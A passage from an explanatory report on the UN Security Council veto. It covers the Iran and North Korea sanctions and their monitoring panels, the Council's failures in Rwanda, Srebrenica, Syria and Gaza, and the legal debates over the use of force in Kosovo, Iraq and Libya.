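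The sanctions remained in force after the veto ended the panel. Britain told the General Assembly on 1 October that they bind every UN member and still require Iran to suspend all enrichment (FCDO's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, a British foreign ministry statement). In the same debate, Waltz said the United States would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, but he didn't explain how it would work. France had already raised the idea of a monitoring team with Britain, Germany and the United States, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The countries in the American-led scheme to intercept suspicious cargo promised to keep enforcing the six resolutions and to share information faster, according to Madata's *ΗΠΑ και σύμμαχοι επιμένουν στους περιορισμούς του ΟΗΕ κατά του Ιράν*, a Greek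 news report.

The Council met again on 27 October, after another vote of eleven to two on the agenda. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had been ready to return for months but had access only to the Bushehr power station (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). On 2 December Iran wrote to reject the Secretary-General's latest report on resolution 2231, arguing that the resolution had expired and he had no mandate to report on it (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*).

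The argument may not matter much for Iran's economy. The restored resolutions still don't ban its oil, and American sanctions and the war do far more damage. In late November the United States added 30 exchange houses, front companies and other intermediaries to its own sanctions list, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The UN resolutions mainly give other governments a legal duty to restrict arms, missile parts and nuclear equipment, and a reason to give Iran when they do.

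### How the sanctions on North Korea tightened

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later and unanimously tightened them after each further nuclear test and after the long-range missile launches of 2017.

| Resolution | What North Korea had done | Main new measures |
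| --- | --- | --- |
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and on luxury imports; asset freezes; a sanctions committee |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second test | Ban on all arms exports; cargo inspections; a panel of experts |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third test | Limits on banking and on cash couriers |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth test | Inspection of all cargo; partial bans on coal and iron exports |
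| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth test | Yearly cap on coal exports; bans on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports |
| 2371 (August 2017) | First intercontinental missiles | Full bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth test | Ban on textile exports; cap of 2 million barrels a year on refined oil imports; no new permits for workers abroad |
| 2397 (December 2017) | A missile able to reach the whole United States | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year and crude oil capped at 4 million; bans on exports of food, machinery and timber; all workers abroad to go home by December 2019 |

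The early sanctions on North Korea targeted its weapons programme and ruling elite. From 2016 the Council sought to cut the country's income as a whole, and by late 2017 American officials estimated that UN bans covered more than 90 per cent of its recorded exports, which had been worth $2.7 billion in 2016. China buys most of those exports, and its recorded purchases fell by almost nine-tenths in 2018.

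North Korea's weapons programme grew despite the sanctions. Its first nuclear test yielded less than a kiloton, but its sixth, in September 2017, probably yielded well over 100 kilotons, several times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. By 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about 50 warheads.

The strictest sanctions seem to have hurt North Korea. It stopped testing nuclear devices and long-range missiles after 2017, and at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019 its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close his main nuclear complex if the United States agreed to lift most of the sanctions imposed since 2016. President Trump refused. But Kim had declared his nuclear force complete just before the pause in testing, so he may have been ready to stop anyway.

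Enforcement was already weakening. The panel of experts repeatedly reported that tankers were secretly transferring oil to North Korean ships at sea. In 2018 and 2019 the United States asked the sanctions committee to declare that North Korea had used up its yearly allowance of refined oil, but Russia and China blocked the request. They didn't need a veto because the committee works by consensus.

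### Two vetoes, and a customer for North Korean shells

In resolution 2397 the Council had committed itself to cutting North Korea's oil supply further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched several in early 2022. In May the United States proposed cutting both oil caps by a quarter. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China cast the first vetoes on North Korea since the sanctions began. They argued that North Korea had got nothing in return for its restraint since 2018 and that more sanctions would mainly hurt civilians.

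In both cases the Council had agreed in advance on what should happen after a violation. For Iran, the sanctions returned unless the Council voted otherwise. For North Korea, the Council still had to pass a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto despite the Council's earlier promise.

Russia soon had stronger reasons to oppose the sanctions, because it was short of ammunition for its war in Ukraine and North Korea had large stocks. North Korean shells and missiles began arriving in Russia in the second half of 2023, although Russia had voted for the Council's 2009 ban on all North Korean arms exports. UN monitors examined a missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024 and concluded that it was North Korean.

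The panel of experts on North Korea was due for its yearly renewal in March 2024. Russia asked for the sanctions themselves to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, which would have let Russia end them by vetoing the renewal. The other members refused. On 28 March thirteen members voted to renew the panel and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. The panel closed at the end of April after almost fifteen years. In June Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty, and that autumn North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region.

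### The monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do some of the panel's work. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team has no UN mandate and reports to the public, not to the sanctions committee.

Its first report, in May 2025, covered the arms trade and estimated that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and as many as nine million shells and rockets in 2024. In return, Russia had supplied air-defence equipment and, between March and October 2024, more than a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the yearly cap.

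The second report, in October 2025, was about cyber theft, which ship inspections do nothing to stop. The UN panel had been investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The new team put the thefts at $1.2 billion in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, most of it from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. That averages about $1.6 billion a year, more than half of what North Korea earned annually from recorded exports before the strictest bans.

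The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries and earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Some of those in Russia assemble military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan, and according to the report the Russian authorities issue student visas to disguise workers as students.

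The Korea Times' *Up to 100,000 NK workers sent abroad* (2026) puts the number of workers at around 100,000, the top of a very wide range. MSMT places 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, which leaves at most about 1,300 in all other countries combined. Before the ban, American officials thought almost 100,000 North Koreans worked abroad, about 20,000 of them outside China and Russia. Most governments seem to have sent their North Korean workers home, but China and Russia, the two permanent members that hosted the most, did not, and North Korea's income from this source may be as high as it was before the ban.

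The team depends on public sources and on what the eleven governments choose to share, and it admits that it can't independently verify every media report it cites. It warned 35 countries before publishing and printed the replies that offered new information. The UN panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, who often weakened its reports, but their involvement made the remaining findings harder to dismiss. The new team consists of the United States and ten of its partners. In their joint statement on the report, they asked the Council to restore the old panel at full strength (FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*).

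North Korea called the report illegal and said its labour agreements were legitimate under its treaties with other countries (The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026)). This legal argument fails because Article 103 puts the Council's orders above such treaties. In October the United States, Australia and the EU imposed their own new sanctions over North Korean workers and hackers. The eleven governments and the EU welcomed them in a joint statement, which North Korea dismissed as a "strategic failure" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)).

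### Why the text outlived the agreement behind it

The permanent members agreed on strict sanctions against Iran and North Korea, and the sanctions have outlasted that agreement. Neither set now has an end date, so the United States, Britain or France can keep both in force by vetoing any resolution to lift them, which is known as the reverse veto. But the panels that monitored the sanctions needed the Council's approval every year, so Russia could end the panels with its own veto. As a result, the sanctions remain in force, but the Council has lost its means of finding out who breaks them.

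The legal positions differ, which may affect how long the sanctions last in practice. Russia does not claim that the resolutions on North Korea have expired. It violates them but denies it, and the student visas suggest that it still sees some disadvantage in being caught. Russia and China have no need to hide their dealings with Iran, because they say the sanctions on it are no longer in force. A government or company that wants to sell arms to Iran can now point to two permanent members that consider the sale lawful.

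China's position matters most for both countries because it is the largest trading partner of each. When China enforced the 2017 resolutions, North Korea's recorded exports collapsed within a year. Western governments can monitor trade and publish their findings, but they can't close China's border with North Korea or stop Chinese refineries from buying Iranian oil, a trade the UN has never banned.

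One possible remedy is to give a panel of experts the same open-ended mandate as the sanctions it monitors. The panel would then continue unless the Council voted to end it, and a veto could block that decision. This would have preserved the North Korea panel in 2024, at least formally. It would not have been enough for the Iran panel, which Russia and China kept idle for a year by refusing to approve its members.

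## Why did the Council fail in Rwanda, Srebrenica and Syria?

The Council did not stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia in 1995 or the Syrian government's attacks on its own people after 2011. The veto explains only the failure in Syria, where Russia used it to protect an ally, though many people blame it for all three. In Rwanda, the governments that could have sent troops did not want to. In Bosnia, the Council declared six towns safe areas and sent too few soldiers to defend them.

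### Rwanda: no veto and no troops

In August 1993 Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army. Both sides wanted an international force to help carry it out. The Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, who went to plan the force and later commanded it, estimated that it needed 4,500 troops. UN officials did not expect the Council to accept that many. The United States had suggested a symbolic 100, and even France, which supported the mission, thought 1,000 would be enough. The officials therefore cut the figure to 2,548 before they put it to the Council, according to an independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister (United Nations, 1999).

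The Council created the force, known as UNAMIR, on 5 October 1993. UN officials had proposed that it help recover illegal weapons, but the Council left that task out. Days earlier, Somali militiamen had killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, where the UN had a large mission. Few governments wanted to take such a risk again.

On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw, and offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, though he admitted it might be a trap.

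Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, and his deputies told UNAMIR's commander, Roméo Dallaire, not to raid the arms cache because they thought the mission's mandate did not allow it. They told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president and to the Belgian, French and American embassies. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that the United States and other permanent members were pressing Annan's department daily to avoid another Somalia. The United Nations inquiry did not criticise Annan's reading of the mandate, but found it "incomprehensible" that officials did so little afterwards. They did not tell the Council about Dallaire's cable, and the inquiry found no sign that they asked it to widen the mandate.

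On 6 April somebody shot down the president's plane, and soldiers and militiamen began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu politicians. The next day soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent, as the plotters had hoped, and campaigned for the UN to withdraw the rest. Human Rights Watch points out that governments waited two weeks to act. On 21 April the Council then unanimously adopted resolution 912, which cut the force to about 270. Rwanda held an elected seat and voted for the resolution, and its ambassador represented the government that was organising the killing.

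Council members and UN officials spent much of those weeks seeking a ceasefire between the army and the rebels. On 28 April Nigeria's ambassador complained that they were paying too little attention to the massacres. On 17 May the Council reversed itself in resolution 918. It found a threat to peace in the region, banned arms sales to Rwanda under Chapter VII and authorised 5,500 troops, though the United States insisted on sending them in stages.

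Hardly any troops came to Rwanda during the genocide. Nineteen governments had told the UN they had troops on standby for peacekeeping, but none would send them. A few African countries offered soldiers but needed others to equip and pay for them. The full force arrived months later, after the Rwandan Patriotic Front had ended the genocide by winning the war. By then, the killers had murdered about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days.

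Security Council Report's *The Security Council Veto*, a list of vetoes, records none on Rwanda in 1994. The law didn't prevent action either, since the Council can call almost anything a threat to the peace. Several elected members later complained that UN officials had kept them poorly informed, and that they had learned what was happening from aid and human rights groups. Their complaint is fair, but France and the United States can't make it, because UNAMIR had been sharing its warnings with them for months.

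Nobody can be sure how many people a stronger response would have saved. Carlsson's inquiry judged that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, but that UNAMIR was too badly equipped and led to do so. In 1998 Scott Feil, an American army officer, drew on a panel of generals to conclude that 5,000 well-armed soldiers could have made a large difference if they had arrived within two weeks. Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, replied that most victims died before a large force could have flown in, and that even a big intervention would have saved about 125,000 Tutsi. That is still a great many people, and because Kuperman's estimate assumes that governments acted only once they knew the killing was genocide, it does less to excuse their ignoring the warnings in January.

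In December 1999 Carlsson told reporters that the "overriding failure" was a lack of resources and commitment (United Nations, *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team*, 1999). The Council did not meet to discuss his report until the following April (United Nations, 2000).

### Srebrenica: a safe area without defenders

In Bosnia the Council did send troops, but it gave them a task they could not carry out. By early 1993 Bosnian Serb forces had been driving Muslims from their homes for a year and had surrounded Srebrenica, a mainly Muslim town in the east. On 16 April, in resolution 819, the Council demanded that everyone treat the town as a "safe area" free from attack. In May it extended the demand to Sarajevo and four other places, and sent 50 unarmed observers.

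In Resolution 836, adopted under Chapter VII on 4 June 1993, the Council told the UN force in Bosnia to "deter attacks" on the safe areas. Britain, France, Russia, Spain and the United States sponsored the resolution. They avoided the words "protect" and "defend", and allowed the peacekeepers to use force "acting in self-defence" and governments to support them with air power. Russia's representative nevertheless told the Council that UN forces would stop any attack on the safe areas. Pakistan and Venezuela abstained, and Venezuela's ambassador predicted that the areas would not be safe at all.

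The force's commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks. The Council instead chose a "light option" of 7,600, described by UN officials, which relied on the threat of air strikes. None of the sponsors offered any soldiers at first, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). Britain and France later sent some, and by mid-1995 the UN had more than 30,000 troops in Bosnia. But the garrison at Srebrenica never grew beyond two or three infantry companies.

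The Council also made it harder for Bosnia to defend itself. Its 1991 arms embargo on Yugoslavia had left the Serbs with most of the heavy weapons. In June 1993 six members, including the United States, voted to exempt Bosnia. The other nine abstained, so the draft failed without a veto. Britain argued that supplying arms was hard to reconcile with keeping peacekeepers on the ground.

In May 1995 NATO bombed Serb positions near Sarajevo, and the Serbs took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage. UN commanders became very reluctant to call for more strikes. On 6 July about 2,000 Serb soldiers with tanks and artillery attacked Srebrenica, where the Dutch battalion had 150 fighting men. The Dutch commander repeatedly asked for air support, but his superiors refused or delayed it, and some requests may never have reached them. The town's Muslim fighters asked for the weapons they had handed over in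 1993. The peacekeepers refused, and one commander explained that defending the town was the UN's responsibility.

NATO aircraft finally bombed Serb vehicles on 11 July, then stopped when the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch hostages and shell the refugees. Srebrenica fell that afternoon. The next day the Council demanded in resolution 1004 that the Serbs withdraw. The Serbs ignored it, and over the following days expelled the women and young children and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

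Annan, by then Secretary-General, signed the United Nations report four years later. He criticised the Council for creating safe areas without the consent of the warring sides or a credible force. He also criticised his own former department, which had told the Council the day before the town fell that the Serbs were not attacking. He doubted that accurate reports would have changed much, since many members had their own sources. He may have been right, but his past role in the department meant he was hardly neutral.

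The shortage of troops only partly explains the failure at Srebrenica. The report concludes that even a narrow reading of resolution 836 allowed air support as soon as the Serbs fired on Dutch posts, five days before the town fell. By the end of August, the UN had moved its most exposed peacekeepers out of the Serbs' reach, and governments were prepared to fight. NATO then began a three-week bombing campaign under the same resolution. The bombing and a Croatian and Bosnian ground offensive brought the Serbs to negotiate.

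Russia was not the main obstacle in 1993 or 1995. It sponsored resolution 836, and its only veto on Bosnia during the war, in December 1994, concerned the movement of goods between Serbia and Bosnia. In July 2015, it vetoed a draft resolution marking the twentieth anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide.

### Syria: eighteen vetoes

Syria's government began shooting protesters in March 2011, and the uprising soon became a civil war. Between October 2011 and July 2023, Russia vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria, and China joined ten of those vetoes, based on votes listed by Security Council Report. In October 2016, in a vote on the bombing of Aleppo, China abstained for the first time instead of joining a Russian veto on Syria.

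Russia sold arms to President Bashar al-Assad, had a naval base on Syria's coast and, from September 2015, bombed his opponents. It also accused Western governments of exceeding the Council's authorisation of force in Libya in 2011 and said it would not let them do so again. China objected to outside pressure for a change of government.

The first two drafts that Russia and China vetoed, in October 2011 and February 2012, condemned the Syrian government's abuses but imposed no sanctions. The third, in July 2012, threatened sanctions if Assad did not stop using heavy weapons and pull his forces out of towns within ten days. Simon Adams, who headed a group that campaigns against mass atrocities, said the killers had taken each veto as a "license to kill" (Global Issues' *Veto Costs Lives as Syrian Civil War Passes Deadly Milestone* (2015)). He put the death toll by then at 220,000. After the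 vetoes, Assad did not need to fear UN sanctions. But Adams's claim is hard to test, because the war was also spreading for other reasons and condemnation alone might not have restrained Assad.

In May 2014 France proposed referring Syria to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Syria had not joined, so the court's prosecutor could investigate there only if the Council asked, as it had for Sudan's Darfur region and Libya. The draft resolution covered crimes by all sides. According to Security Council Report, 65 states co-sponsored it and every other Council member voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it.

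The United States also wanted to protect its own client, and agreed to support the referral only after making sure that the court could not prosecute Israelis over the occupation of the Golan Heights, diplomats told The Moscow Times (2014).

### The chemical weapons resolution that passed

The Council could still act when Russia wanted it to. In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Assad to give up his chemical weapons. On 27 September the Council unanimously made the plan binding in resolution 2118. By the following June, Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

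This is the best result the Council achieved in Syria. It depended on an American threat to use force without the Council's permission, and it suited Russia, which wanted to prevent the bombing. Under the resolution, the Council would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would take another vote.

Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons. In 2015, after repeated chlorine attacks, the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team of experts from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The team could name who was responsible for an attack, whereas earlier investigators could establish only whether a chemical weapon had been used. It blamed Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent, and Syria's government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun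 in April 2017.

In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks. Russia then vetoed three drafts to extend the investigators' mandate, on 24 October, 16 November and 17 November, and the team closed. Russia complained that the team's experts had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that others collected. These were weaknesses, but Russia could have asked for better methods without closing the team three weeks after it blamed Assad. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, Russia also vetoed an American draft to create a replacement.

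The following June, members of the chemical weapons organisation, where no country has a veto, voted to let its staff identify attackers. The staff later blamed Syria's air force for several more attacks, including the one on Douma, but only the Council could have ordered every state to impose sanctions.

Five of Russia's eighteen vetoes concerned food and medicine. In 2014 the Council had let UN convoys enter Syria from neighbouring countries through four border crossings without Assad's consent. This permission had an expiry date, so Russia could use its veto to bargain over each renewal. By July 2020 only one crossing remained, and in July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month extension for it. The UN then had to rely on the government's consent.

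### Gaza: another ally, another veto

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. By September 2025 Israel's military response had killed more than 65,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters. In those two years the United States, Israel's main arms supplier, vetoed six drafts calling for a humanitarian pause or a ceasefire, each time casting the only vote against.

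American diplomats said that the drafts did not condemn Hamas or recognise Israel's right to defend itself, and that a ceasefire without a hostage deal would leave Hamas in power. The argument was stronger in 2023 than later, since the drafts of June and September 2025 demanded the release of all hostages, although they did not make the ceasefire depend on it.

Russia and China vetoed two American drafts on Gaza, in October 2023 and March 2024. They said the second did not clearly demand a ceasefire. Three days after the second veto, the United States abstained on resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan, and the resolution passed by fourteen votes to none. The American ambassador then called it non-binding, and the fighting continued.

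The United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey negotiated a ceasefire in Gaza in October 2025 without the Council. On 17 November the Council endorsed President Trump's plan for the territory in resolution 2803, which the United States had written. The resolution welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee Gaza's reconstruction, and authorised a stabilisation force to use "all necessary measures" until the end of 2027. The force answers to the board, which need only report to the Council every six months.

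Russia and China complained that the plan left the Council with almost no control, but they abstained. The Palestinian Authority and several Arab governments supported the plan, and a veto would have made Russia and China responsible for blocking it. As with Syria's chemical weapons, the Council acted once the permanent member protecting its ally had negotiated terms it could accept.

### Promises not to use the veto

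Under two proposals, the five permanent members would voluntarily give up the veto when civilians face mass killing. Neither proposal would amend the Charter. An amendment would need the consent of all five.

France suggested in 2013 that the five permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed that the Secretary-General decide, at the request of at least 50 states, whether a case qualified. He made an exception for a permanent member's "vital national interests", which could cover almost any veto a government cared about. In 2015 France and Mexico put the idea into a political declaration without that exception, and more than 100 states have supported it. France is the only permanent member among them. President François Hollande also promised that France would not use its veto in such cases, whatever the other permanent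 members did.

The second proposal, also made in 2015, is a code of conduct from the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, about two dozen small and medium-sized states that want to change how the Council works. Signatories promise to support timely action against genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution intended to prevent or end them. The promise applies to elected members too. More than 120 states have signed, including Britain and France, but China, Russia and the United States have not.

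The code leaves each government to judge whether a draft is credible and whether atrocities are taking place. In September 2025, for example, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Israel and the United States rejected the finding, and two days later the United States cast its sixth veto. Even if the United States had signed the code, it could have claimed that the code did not apply.

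There is no good evidence that either promise has changed a vote. Fourteen of Russia's eighteen vetoes on Syria came after 2015. Britain and France have not vetoed a draft on their own or together since the 1980s, so they gave up little. The code allows abstentions, and Britain abstained on three of the Gaza drafts that the United States vetoed. But it had also abstained on most of the drafts about Israel that the United States vetoed between 2001 and 2006. Vetoes have continued in 2026, including on the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

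The promises may have discouraged some vetoes, but nobody can count them because a government can drop its objection in private before a vote. They may also encourage elected members to put drafts to a vote when they expect a veto, so that the permanent member must defend the veto in public. But the code's promise to support timely action does not oblige anyone to provide soldiers, which Dallaire lacked in Rwanda.

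## What follows when states use force without the Council?

The Council could have authorised a rescue in Rwanda, but no government would send the troops. Five years later, NATO governments bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo even though the Council would not authorise the use of force.

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states from using force against one another. The two accepted exceptions are self-defence under Article 51 and action the Council has authorised. Governments that go to war when neither exception applies usually claim that one does.

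### Kosovo: a war without a vote

Kosovo was a mainly Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. By 1998 Serbian forces were fighting the rebel Kosovo Liberation Army and driving Albanian civilians from their homes.

The Council adopted three Chapter VII resolutions on Kosovo that year. In March it imposed an arms embargo. In September, in resolution 1199, it found a threat to the peace and told Yugoslavia to withdraw the units it was using against civilians. The vote was fourteen to none, with China abstaining. NATO then threatened air strikes, and Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, agreed to withdraw the units and admit foreign monitors. In October the Council endorsed his promises in resolution 1203. Russia and China abstained, and China stated that the text did not authorise force or the threat of it (Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, *The Kosovo Crisis*).

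The truce soon failed. The rebels stepped up their attacks as the army left, and the army returned with tanks. On 15 January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak. Peace talks in France broke down when Yugoslavia refused to sign the proposed agreement, and on 24 March NATO began bombing.

NATO governments expected a veto, so they did not ask the Council for permission. The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, told the Council that a country in this position would always prefer a specific resolution, but that the rigid views of "one or two members" had made one unobtainable, according to the United Nations' *NATO Action Against Serbian Military Targets Prompts Divergent Views* (1999). A failed request would also have damaged their legal case. Several of them, including France, claimed authority from the earlier resolutions, and that claim would have been hard to maintain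 just after the Council had refused permission.

The alliance never agreed on a legal argument. It listed several factors that together gave it "a sufficient legal basis", including Yugoslavia's defiance, the risk of a humanitarian disaster and the unlikelihood that the Council would pass another resolution. The last factor is odd, because it makes the Council's expected refusal to authorize force part of the legal basis for using it. Only Belgium and Britain clearly claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, which would allow states to use force to stop mass suffering in another country. Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, said the decision "must not become a precedent".

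On 26 March 1999 Russia proposed a draft resolution, written with Belarus and India, declaring NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia a threat to international peace and demanding an immediate end to it. China and Namibia joined Russia in voting for it, and twelve members voted against. Britain, France and the United States could have vetoed the draft, so the vote mattered for the size of the majority against it. Miller reported in *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses* (1999) that the majority's size surprised many diplomats. Seven of the twelve were outside NATO: Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia.

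Some NATO governments cited this vote as support for the war, although refusing to condemn a war is different from authorising it. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos list Argentina and Gabon among the states that had opposed the attacks two days earlier. Argentina's ambassador said he could not accept a text that ignored the earlier resolutions and the suffering in Kosovo, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999). Outside the Council, most governments that took a position criticised the bombing.

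NATO stopped bombing on 10 June, after Milosevic agreed to pull his troops out of Kosovo. The same day, the Council authorised an international force for Kosovo and put the UN in charge of governing it (resolution 1244), but it did not approve the bombing that had made this possible.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

In 2000 the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the former Swedish minister Carl Tham, called the war "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not authorised it. The commission thought it legitimate because governments had tried every diplomatic option and because the war had freed most of Kosovo's people from a long oppression. To close this gap between law and legitimacy, the commission proposed conditions for future interventions, such as grave abuses, an aim of protecting civilians and a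 reasonable chance of success.

The phrase is honest, since the usual reading of the Charter leaves little room for the war, as even the US Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo and NATO* acknowledged. A government that admits to breaking a rule for good reason also does less damage to the rule than one that reinterprets it to fit. The German lawyer Bruno Simma argued in *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* that "only a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality, but that turning the exception into a policy would undermine the whole system. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement* (1999), Kofi Annan said on the first day of bombing that force may sometimes be "legitimate in the pursuit of peace", but that the Council should be involved in any decision to use it.

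Critics object that nobody has the job of deciding which illegal wars are legitimate, and that every government believes its own wars are. The facts of Kosovo are also less clear than the verdict suggests. The United States told the Council in the first days of the war that Serbian forces had displaced more than 250,000 people, but most of the roughly 850,000 who fled the province left after the bombing began. NATO's defenders say Milosevic had already planned to expel them, but they can't prove how many would have stayed if NATO had not bombed.

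Most states refused to make the commission's verdict a rule. In 2000 the Group of 77, which represented more than 130 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. In 2005 all UN members agreed that they were prepared to act against mass atrocities "through the Security Council". A government therefore cannot treat "illegal but legitimate" as permission to start a war, even if the phrase may be a fair judgment on one that has ended.

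### Iraq: could an old authorisation revive?

The United States and Britain, with a few allies, invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. Britain's legal case was that the Council had already authorised the war, in three steps:

1. In resolution 678 of 1990 it let states use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In resolution 687 of 1991 it suspended this authority without ending it, because the ceasefire depended on Iraq's disarmament.
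3. In resolution 1441 of November 2002 it found Iraq in "material breach" of the ceasefire terms, gave it "a final opportunity to comply" and warned of "serious consequences". When Iraq failed to comply, the authority of 1990 revived.

The United States made the same argument and added a claim of self-defence.

The idea of revival dated back to at least January 1993, when American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq on similar grounds. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then Secretary-General, said the raids had a mandate from the Council.

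The texts do not support this argument well, though. The Council gave its authority in 1990 to states helping Kuwait, which by 2003 had been free for twelve years. Under resolution 687, the ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted the terms, and the Council itself was to take any "further steps" needed to enforce them. Resolution 1441 required inspectors to report Iraqi obstruction to the Council, which would then meet to "consider the situation". An early American draft of that resolution had included "all necessary means", but the other members would not accept the phrase.

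Members' statements at the unanimous vote are even harder to reconcile with the claim. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, also denied any automaticity and said the matter would return to the Council for discussion. China, France and Russia issued a joint statement to the same effect. But Negroponte added that if the Council failed to act, the resolution would not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. Members had therefore agreed that the Council would meet again, but left open whether it would have to vote.

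The British Attorney General, Peter Goldsmith, spent months on this question. In January 2003 he provisionally thought that the Council had to take another decision. He changed his mind after talking to Greenstock and American officials. On 7 March he advised the prime minister, Tony Blair, that there was a "reasonable case" for going ahead without one. He added that a second resolution was the safest course and that he could not be confident a court would agree with him. Ten days later he published a short answer to Parliament that gave his conclusion but left out his doubts. On the same day Britain, Spain and the United States abandoned their draft of a second resolution because they did not have nine votes and France had promised a veto.

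Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she thought the Iraq war unlawful. In 2010 a Dutch inquiry found that nobody could reasonably read resolution 1441 as authorising it. Britain's inquiry, in 2016, did not rule on the war's legality but called the way ministers had settled the question "far from satisfactory".

The invaders found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so they had been wrong about the main fact. That does not quite refute the legal claim, because an incomplete declaration also breached resolution 1441. But Goldsmith had warned that the case needed strong evidence of Iraqi non-compliance, and Blair's office replied that it was the prime minister's "unequivocal view" that Iraq was in breach. UN inspectors were still working in Iraq and wanted more time when a few governments took over a decision that the Council had kept for itself.

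### Libya: a mandate with no end date

In Libya the Council did authorise force. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was closing in on Benghazi, a city held by rebels, and he had threatened to show them no mercy. In resolution 1973 the Council allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but excluded an occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

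The first air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi. NATO then took command and kept bombing for seven months. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue for as long as he was in power. The rebels rejected a ceasefire plan from the African Union because it let him stay. France airdropped weapons to the rebels. On 20 October, after NATO aircraft hit his convoy, rebels captured and killed him.

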